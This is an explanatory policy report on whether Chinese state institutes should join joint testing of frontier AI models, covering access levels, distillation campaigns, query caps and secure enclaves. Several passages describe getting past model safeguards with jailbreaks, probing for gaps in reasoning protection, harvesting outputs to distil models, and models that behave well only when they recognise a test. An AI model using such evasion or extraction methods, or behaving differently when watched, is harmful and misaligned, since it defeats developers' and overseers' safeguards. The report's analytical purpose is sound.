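# Security objections to including Chinese state bodies in joint testing of frontier AI models

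## Joint model testing, China's place in it, and the objection

In joint testing of frontier AI models, institutes from two or more governments evaluate the same model and share access to it, their test methods or their results. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and the United Kingdom have tested such models together before release, and a wider group of governments has run joint exercises on models that were already public. China's government takes part in neither, although Chinese developers work close to the frontier.

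The security objection to including China is that its state institutes would pass what they learned from joint testing to Chinese developers or the Chinese military, leaving the United States and its allies less safe than if they had tested without China. The matter became more pressing in 2026, when the United States and China opened a formal dialogue on AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That is a smaller step than joint testing, because two governments can discuss how they test without giving each other access to a model. An argument against sharing a model therefore does not automatically apply to exchanging testing practices.

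### What a testing institute does

A test before release begins with pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to use a model before the public can. In the simplest arrangement, the institute's staff send requests to the model over a network, while the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's machines. To measure skill at hacking, the testers may build a small computer network with deliberate weaknesses, give the model a command line and count how often it breaks in. For biology, they may ask it troubleshooting questions that come up in a laboratory and have specialists grade the answers. They also use prompts known as jailbreaks to attack the safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that should stop a model from helping with such tasks.

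A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Institutes therefore put a good deal of work into elicitation, the techniques for getting a model's best performance on a task. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts can all raise a score without any change to the model. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the think tank IAPS, judged that evaluation was far from a solved problem. Existing methods could not establish whether a system might act on its own in unexpected ways, and it was uncertain how well test results carry over to the real world. The weakness of existing methods gives institutes a reason to pool their work, but it also makes a good method as valuable to a rival as to a partner.

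Institutes that test together can share three things:

- access to the model, so that the partner can put its own questions to it;
- evaluation methods, which are the tasks, tools and scoring rules for measuring what a model can do or tends to do;
- risk findings, which are results that say what dangerous thing a model can do, or where its safeguards fail.

In the hacking example, access is an account on the developer's system. The method is the practice network and the software that lets the model operate a command line. The finding might be that the model broke in seven times out of ten, or that a certain kind of prompt switches off its refusals. An institute can share either the practice network or the findings and withhold the other. Access is harder to share on its own, because anyone who can query a model can produce findings about it with their own methods.

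Sensitivity also varies within a single heading. "Evaluation methods", for example, can range from a harmless list of topics to know-how that a developer would pay for. Adan and colleagues considered it low-risk to share how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing and for what, the software for running evaluations, and what it counts as an AI incident. They expected institutes to hold back details of a model's architecture and elicitation techniques, because others could use both to build more powerful systems. They thought methods for testing national security risks might best stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

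They saw both benefits and risks in sharing findings. Sharing some results would spare institutes from repeating one another's work and would inform those without access to a model. But a result on a model's usefulness for cyberattacks has security implications of its own, and companies might be less willing to give an institute access to their models if they knew the results would be shared.

### What governments have tested together

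The closest cooperation so far is between the American and British institutes. In November 2024 they published the results of a joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, and in December 2024 they did the same for OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The test of Anthropic's model also covered safeguards, and in most cases the American testers got past the built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. The tests dealt with unreleased models and subjects of direct military and criminal interest, and the two governments that ran them have a very old intelligence partnership.

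The wider group began that same November in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"). NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists its initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as chair. They agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and information sharing. China has not joined the Network, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

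The Network's joint exercises have been much less sensitive than the US-UK tests. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to NIST, the pilot covered general academic knowledge, "closed-domain" hallucination (a model inventing things that are not in the text it was given) and performance in several languages. The members concluded that small differences in procedure, and in how testers optimise a model, can change the result.

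Llama 3.1 405B was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A laboratory in Beijing could have put the same questions to it on the same day. Leaving China out of the pilot therefore did not restrict its access to the model, though it did deny China some experience of running one test across several institutes. The Network announced the main lesson from that experience publicly.

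Later exercises came slightly closer to sensitive subjects. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, members tested the safeguards of two more downloadable models in ten languages. In mid-2025 they tried out ways of testing AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking. The purpose was still to find out how to test, and only the hacking work had an obvious connection to security.

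The United States put its sensitive work outside the Network. NIST announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) on the same day it launched the Network. In TRAINS, the US institute works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and others. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, and one of its stated aims is to keep adversaries from misusing American innovation. The taskforce is purely American, so even the nine other members of the Network were outside it.

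Access to unreleased models depends on the companies. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said that the government was consulting with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and he predicted that Google's and OpenAI's models would make jumps in capability like that of Anthropic's Mythos. His remark does not establish that all three had testing agreements with CAISI, because the government can consult a company without testing its models.

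Such agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to let its model be shared further. Adan and colleagues thought companies probably dealt with the American and British governments largely because they have offices in those countries and feel government pressure that the Network as a body cannot apply. They advised against extending pre-deployment access to the whole Network because the information is too sensitive to spread widely, perhaps even among core members; companies and the two leading institutes would rather keep their bilateral arrangements; and the Network cannot enforce compliance. That advice concerned friendly governments. Only the United States and Britain have access to unreleased models, and China is one of many countries without it.

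### Where China stands

China was present at the start of this diplomacy. The British government invited it to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but only to some of the meetings, according to Adan and colleagues. Before the San Francisco launch a year later, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hinted that Chinese scientists might attend, which would have included individuals without their government.

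At that time China had no official national institute to send. Since February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions with varying ties to the state, has presented itself abroad as the Chinese counterpart to an AI safety institute. It is now a candidate to represent China in joint testing, though a group of institutions is an odd match for a single government laboratory with its own testers.

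China has also built its own forum. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members and which soon grew to 37, mostly from the Global South. The editorial contrasts it with Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains with 26 signatories. Countries do not fall neatly into these two camps. Australia, a founding member of the Network, signed the latest Pax Silica declaration in November 2026 and within days agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance. Australia thus has its own channel to China, whatever the Network decides about membership.

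### The US-China talks of 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. It is unclear what the first meeting, in Beijing in May, settled about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to the May and September meetings together, without separating what each contributed. Bessent said in May that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal reported him adding that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that Washington would write American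 practices and values into the guardrails and then take them to the world. On that account, the talks were a way to spread American testing practice abroad, which is in tension with the idea that this practice should be kept secret.

The first formal steps came in September. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury and commerce officials, rather than testing institutes, therefore opened the subject. At the talks before the summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

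The Washington summit that followed produced written commitments to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost line for line and do not mention testing. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange by November, while the Chinese text promises it in November.

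Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would require using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups. In October, the experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive governance, and thought incident notices were a more likely result.

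Testing first came up publicly on 10 November, nine days before a summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent, in prepared remarks in New York, said Washington expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for assessing and testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he said the two sides had already agreed to set up the incident channel, which made it a joint commitment, while the exchange of testing practices was only Washington's expectation.

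Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. Still, Trump's tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

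Bessent gave the most specific account of Shenzhen, also on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi's published words about human control are similar, but they are general and do not mention the military. On testing, neither AsiaOne nor VOA reports that the exchange of practices took place in Shenzhen, or that the dialogue held a separate session there.

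TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the end of November, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. The American side had orally announced guardrails and a rule on military decisions, and an exchange of testing practices was still only expected. Neither government had offered the other access to a model in any of these statements.

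### The objection in five premises

The conclusion that Chinese state bodies must stay out of joint testing needs all of the following:

1. Joint testing passes on useful information.
2. Chinese state bodies would relay that information to Chinese developers or to the military.
3. China could not soon get it in another way.
4. The harm from passing it on exceeds the safety that joint testing would gain.
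5. No safeguard, and no narrower form of cooperation, removes the harm.

"Useful" has to mean useful for building a stronger model, attacking someone else's, or military planning. Access to a model might help with building one through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. An elicitation technique might help a developer get more out of a model it already has. A finding that a certain prompt defeats an American model's safeguards would interest an attacker. A downloadable model's score on academic questions would serve none of these purposes. The premise is plausible for some of the things shared and close to absurd for others, so it has to be argued separately for each.

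Relay may be deliberate or unintended. Those who expect deliberate relay usually point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology and research available to the armed forces. Adan and colleagues worried about members with weak cybersecurity, quite apart from China, because anyone who breaks into a badly protected institute can take its secrets. An advocate of exclusion therefore does not need to prove that any Chinese scientist is acting in bad faith, but the worry about weak cybersecurity also applies to some governments that are already members.

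The premise about other sources depends on timing. Chinese developers can download an open-weight model as soon as it is released, and can try to buy or borrow access to a commercial one after its launch, so joint testing may give them access only weeks earlier. The advantage would last longer for a model that its developer never releases widely, or for a method that institutes keep to themselves.

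Under these three premises, the harm depends on how much the information is worth, how likely it is to reach a developer or a military user, and how much sooner it would arrive than from other sources. If any of these is close to zero, so is the harm. For example, proving that Chinese institutes answer to the state does not show that it would be harmful to give them information anyone can read on a government website.

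Adan and colleagues made the basic case for wider membership: no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks or AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, and standards that exclude a country with leading AI developers leave a large gap. Yet China's presence could also reduce safety directly. If American companies responded by withdrawing voluntary access, CAISI would know less about the models most in need of testing, even if the Chinese side never passed on any information.

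The objection depends heavily on its last premise. Without it, the other four support only a rule against the kinds of sharing that do harm. A person may accept that no Chinese institute should have access to an unreleased American model and still favour an incident channel, shared research, or a common protocol that each side applies to its own models at home. To rule those out too, the objector has to show that each one leaks something important or leads to deeper sharing that nobody could then refuse.

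### Who argues for what

American officials have voiced parts of this argument, though mostly about AI in general rather than testing. Bessent told CNBC, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that keeping the technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. VOA wrote in October that Trump does not want the United States to share its lead with China. The Commerce Department applied similar reasoning three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without owning the hardware. An objector could say that remote use of an unreleased model, like remote use of a chip, is a transfer worth stopping, although a few weeks of testing give a much smaller benefit than months of rented computing.

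Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has a different complaint. He supports dialogue with China but wrote in September, in a post that Stan quotes, that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His concern is who makes the rules for American companies. That objection would apply to a joint testing body even if China learned nothing from it, and no technical safeguard would resolve it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, came closer to the security objection at a panel discussion that VOA reported. He said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship allows. Even so, he saw some use in dialogue to help both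 governments understand the risks and build confidence.

None of these four has set out a full case against Chinese participation in testing, and Bessent is the official who announced the likely exchange of testing practices. Adan and colleagues, who want China partly included, give a more detailed account of the dangers. They proposed three tiers of membership for the Network. Core members would vote and see all shared resources, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but would not vote. Observers would contribute expertise to particular projects. They suggested that the Chinese government could be an associate or, if that went too far, that individual scholars and institutions could be observers. Their candidates included a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT,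 a think tank inside China's industry ministry, which they flagged as closer to the state than the others.

They also favoured working groups with a fixed end date for this purpose, since a collaboration that went badly would then last only as long as the project and would teach the members something about whom to admit next time. This is a sensible precaution against a partner who proves useless or obstructive. It offers less protection against one who copies the shared material in the first week, so the scheme depends on what the core members agree to share.

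They accepted that some of what institutes know would help a rival, but denied that this settles the matter for everything else. They were stricter on unreleased models than the objection requires, since they would not have shared access even within a Network of ten friendly members. Their conditional inclusion and outright exclusion lead to the same policy on access, but differ on working groups, standards, evaluation software and definitions of an incident.

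## What access to an unreleased model would reveal, and whether access can be limited

Developers can give an outside tester anything from an account on their system to a copy of the model itself. The security objection is weak for an account and overwhelming for a copy, so anyone who raises it needs to specify which kind of access they oppose.

### What a tester learns at each level of access

Query access, the kind any customer has, shows what the product can do on the tester's own tasks and how often its safeguards block requests. It reveals little about how the developer trained the model, beyond hints such as its knowledge cutoff date. But a tester can use the answers to train another model, and one who tries enough wordings will learn which kinds of request get past the safeguards. Every test of safeguards needs this level of access, because the safeguards have to be on.

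Refusals make it hard to measure what a model could do without them. A model that declines to attack a practice network may lack the skill or may only be refusing, and testers can tell the difference only if the developer switches some safeguards off. Anthropic has already done this with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, according to a company announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

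Someone with access to a model without safeguards can benefit from it without copying it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an earlier Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A tester could use such a model to find more vulnerabilities and pass a few of them to a hacking unit.

Switching safeguards off would also remove an obstacle to copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it judged less well protected. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own safeguards, but it also reports no such attempts on its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. A Chinese institute that tested Mythos would have access to a model that Chinese developers have apparently not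 managed to reach.

Many recent models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers often hide or summarise. A tester who can read this reasoning can see where the model misunderstood a task, and sometimes whether it recognised the task as a test. This is useful for measuring hacking skill, and almost essential for judging whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Rival developers also want the reasoning because it shows how the model reached its answer, and Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning to keep others from training on it.

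Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. A developer can allow this without handing over the model by running the training on its own machines with examples the tester supplies. Testers learn how easily further training removes the safeguards, and whether it brings out abilities that prompts alone do not. They need this most when the developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model or to publish its parameters, and can usually do without it if the model will only answer queries. A rival would learn how the model responds to training in a given field, and could question a customised version for as long as the access lasted.

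Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, or trained parameters, can run it without limits or logs, study its internal workings, work out its size and design, and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the copy back. Some research on a model's internals needs the weights, but outside researchers can do that work on the developer's machines. None of the subjects that the American and British institutes tested in 2024 requires handing over a copy, so the danger of giving China the weights has little bearing on joint testing of that kind.

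### How distillation works

Below the level of the weights, the main worry about helping a rival developer is distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A developer typically goes through these steps:

1. It picks an ability that the student lacks, such as repairing faults in large programs, and writes or collects thousands of tasks that call for it.
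2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers by running the code, comparing results with known solutions or having a model grade them.
4. It trains the student on what is left.
5. It tests the student, looks for remaining gaps and starts again with new tasks.

In the training step, the student gets a task *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the answer is the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum reaches zero only when the student would give the teacher's answer with certainty. An answer that includes the reasoning has many more tokens to learn from, and those tokens show how to reach the result.

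A teacher model can also grade a student model's own attempts at a task, and the student then learns from the scores through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric for this purpose.

The student does not receive the teacher's parameters or design, and its developer still needs computing power to train it. How much the student gains is disputed. In its September report, Anthropic said its research had found that a student's skills in biology or hacking can improve even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, gives a more cautious assessment and describes the gains as uneven. According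 to the article, they can be very large where a laboratory lacks its own complete training process for an ability, but most distillation is routine work in which a model helps to clean up existing data.

### The accusation of 8 September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had used fraudulent accounts, and resellers that disguise where requests come from, to extract billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

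The agencies also said that distillation strengthens military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies, according to *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026). The article also cites a Reuters report of 31 July that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of leading American models.

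The advisory was more cautious about the Chinese government's role, using the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld called this an inference, since the advisory presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

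China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly in AI, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The American agencies had accepted that distillation is a normal technique but objected to its covert use on a huge scale. In the remarks AP quotes, neither ministry addressed the fraudulent accounts.

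Some details of the accusation are hard to reconcile. According to SecureWorld's report of it, DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on the outputs of models including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the first versions of both, so this can be true only of later versions. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic's report from the same month mentioned only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked or left out.

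The American developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made similar accusations in February (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months.

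These counts come from a company that competes with the accused and supports export controls on chips. They are also little help in estimating how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The campaigns are good evidence that Chinese developers would want the transcripts of a joint test, but since all the accused are companies, they are no evidence that a state institute would hand the transcripts over, which the objection also assumes.

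Anthropic reported that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillers can start on a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale, so any head start from access before release would be short.

### A test run compared with a distillation campaign

A joint test might add roughly 135,000 exchanges with the model. This illustrative total assumes that an institute asks 1,500 biology and chemistry questions ten times each (15,000 exchanges) and sends 20,000 requests to probe the safeguards. It also assumes 200 hacking and programming tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50 steps per attempt (100,000 exchanges, if each step counts as one). The table compares the total with the campaigns for which Anthropic has published figures.

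| Company | Period | Exchanges (more than) | Multiple of the test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 3 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 25 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 90 |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 96 |
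| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 170 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1,100 |

The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would match the whole test run in about 65 minutes. Even a test ten times as large would come to less than 1% of that campaign's total exchanges. But the smallest campaign in the table was about the size of the test run, and Anthropic still thought it worth exposing.

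Raw counts are a poor measure of value, however. Many of the harvested exchanges were ordinary traffic. Moonshot, for example, silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, according to Anthropic, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Specialists choose an institute's tasks to be hard, and many tasks come with a way of marking the result, so a developer would have less sorting to do. If one test output were worth a hundred harvested ones, the test run would be worth about as much as MiniMax's campaign. To equal Alibaba's, each output would have to be worth more than a thousand. Nobody has published a measurement of this ratio. Anthropic says only that in its own research it achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

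The count also does not reflect whether the tester can see the model's reasoning. Several of the accused laboratories worked hard to extract this reasoning from Claude, but a tester with full access would be given it.

The most important difference is that the distillers questioned models with their safeguards on, while a test of dangerous capabilities would produce unfiltered answers about hacking and biology, from a model that may never go on general sale in that form. Chinese developers cannot collect those answers through a reseller. A joint test would add very little to what they already harvest on coding and general reasoning. The objection is much stronger for unfiltered answers in dangerous subjects, where even a few thousand transcripts could matter.

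### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already ordered a company to withhold AI models from foreigners. On 12 June 2026, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it told Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

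The legal basis was export control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. American controls had previously focused on chips and chipmaking tools. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, which is why the order covered foreign nationals working in Anthropic's own offices.

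Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities, so distillation does not seem to have been the trigger. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic called the weakness narrow and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

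The suspension lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. NDTV Profit found that neither side had explained what changed technically.

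An advocate of exclusion can point out that the US government considered a single weakness in one model's safeguards serious enough to cut off every foreigner's access. Joint testing is meant to find such weaknesses, and a participating Chinese institute would know about them before the developer had fixed them. But the order was a blunt response to a problem that the two sides resolved in 18 days, and it treated British and Chinese customers alike. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China anyway. The episode is better evidence of what the government can do at short notice than of a settled view about which foreigners are dangerous.

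### Query caps and testing on the developer's premises

The simplest limit on access is a cap on the number of queries. Caps work poorly on the open market, where Anthropic found a single network of resellers running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. They should work much better on a testing institute, which has one known account and a reputation to lose. Some evidence suggests that developers can also reduce what distillers collect. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. This early result comes from Anthropic itself and reflects several measures combined, including changes to how much reasoning users can see.

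A cap on exchanges makes rare dangers harder to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. If each attempt took a single exchange, the 135,000 exchanges in the example above would allow 45 such searches, while a cap of 5,000 would allow one. A cap can leave room for decent testing and still be tiny compared with the number of exchanges in a distillation campaign.

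No cap on requests that allows useful testing can stop knowledge of the model's weaknesses from leaking. A tester who finds a gap in the safeguards can pass it on in one sentence. In one case that Anthropic describes, a laboratory used just over 12,000 trial requests to look for gaps in the protection of Claude's reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the attempts that had worked.

Developers could also make the outputs less useful for training. The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, while informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of any change. A Chinese state institute might belong to both groups. If the developer secretly degraded the answers, the institute's results would be worthless, and the cooperation would probably end if the institute found out. Telling the institute would allow it to report that it had tested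 a weakened version, but testing a weakened version would defeat much of the purpose.

Testing on the developer's premises guards against bulk copying more reliably. Visiting testers would use the developer's computers under supervision and take away only agreed notes. This requires no new technology, because the model already runs on machines that the developer controls. Visitors can't memorise 135,000 transcripts, but they can remember that a certain kind of request defeats a safeguard, and they can form a good idea of how strong the model is.

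The arrangement also carries a risk for the testing institute, which has to trust the company not to copy its tasks from the company's machines and train the next model to pass them. For a Chinese institute with test questions about nuclear or biological weapons, that could be as unwelcome as handing over the model would be for the Americans. Testing at an office in California would not avoid American law either. The deemed export rule applies to foreign visitors inside the country, so the US government would have to permit the visit.

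### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment is meant to hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. It relies on processors with a protected area, often called an enclave, whose contents stay encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. Before either party sends anything secret, the processor issues a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both parties check that it is the one they agreed on. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted test. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result.

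Chipmakers already sell hardware that can do this for AI models. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has run a pilot with Anthropic and the British institute in which an old public model stood in for a secret one. The pilot shows that the basic exchange can work between parties who trust each other reasonably well. Testing a frontier model would be far harder for two hostile governments, because each would have to assume that the other was trying to breach the system's security.

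If the enclave is secure, distillation stops being a concern, because the test results contain too little information to train a useful model. If the program reports only whether the model passed or failed each of 1,000 tasks, it releases at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about as much as a line or two of text. Even a tester who had secretly designed the tasks to smuggle out information could not get more than that from one run. An overall score between 0 and 100, rounded to a whole number, carries fewer than seven bits.

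The result itself may still be sensitive. A military planner could learn from a single score that an American model can break into a well-defended network.

The hardware is another weak point. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of this kind, and the attacks are easier for someone who can physically handle the machine. An American developer would therefore not want the machine in Beijing, and a Chinese institute would have reason to distrust one in California, especially as American companies design the leading chips. Placing it in a third country under joint guard would reduce the problem but add considerable expense and delay.

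Secure environments are also much better suited to a fixed set of tasks that a program can mark than to finding weaknesses in safeguards. Skilled testers looking for weaknesses read each answer before deciding what to try next. Showing them the answers gives up much of the secrecy, but they will miss weaknesses otherwise. An enclave could therefore run a standard hacking test for a Chinese institute, but it could not replace an expert who spends two weeks trying to get past the safeguards.

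### A third country's institute as tester

The United States and China could also ask an institute in a third country to test the model and share an agreed part of its findings with both. The Chinese side might propose tasks without using the model. The joint tests with Britain and the Network's pilot show that foreign institutes can do the technical work, but they don't show that one institute can serve two rivals at once.

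Choosing the institute would be difficult. Britain's has the experience and the developers' trust, but Beijing would see Britain as a close intelligence partner of the United States. An institute that both governments regarded as neutral might have fewer skilled testers and weaker defences against hackers. Those defences would matter because an institute holding unreleased American and Chinese models would be an obvious target for spies from both countries and elsewhere. Having the institute test the models in a secure environment would help, because it would then have no readable copy of either model to lose.

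The institute would also need a rule for when to disclose safeguard failures. If it told Beijing immediately about a failure in an American model, it would reveal the weakness before it was repaired, but if it said nothing, the Chinese side would wonder what else it was hiding. It could tell the developer first and both governments after the repair, as software researchers commonly do with security flaws. The delay would protect that model's users, but the Chinese side might still learn about a kind of weakness that other models share.

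The US government would keep a veto even if a third-country institute tested a frontier American model on China's behalf. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, so its wording covered British and Singaporean testers as well as Chinese ones. The institute could test the model only as long as the Commerce Department allowed it, and in June the department gave Anthropic's customers no notice.

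## What evaluation methods and risk findings would reveal

A Chinese institute could take part in joint testing without querying an American model. It might run a shared test on Chinese models and compare scores, or read what the American and British testers had found. Limiting access to the American model would not stop a rival from learning from the test or its results.

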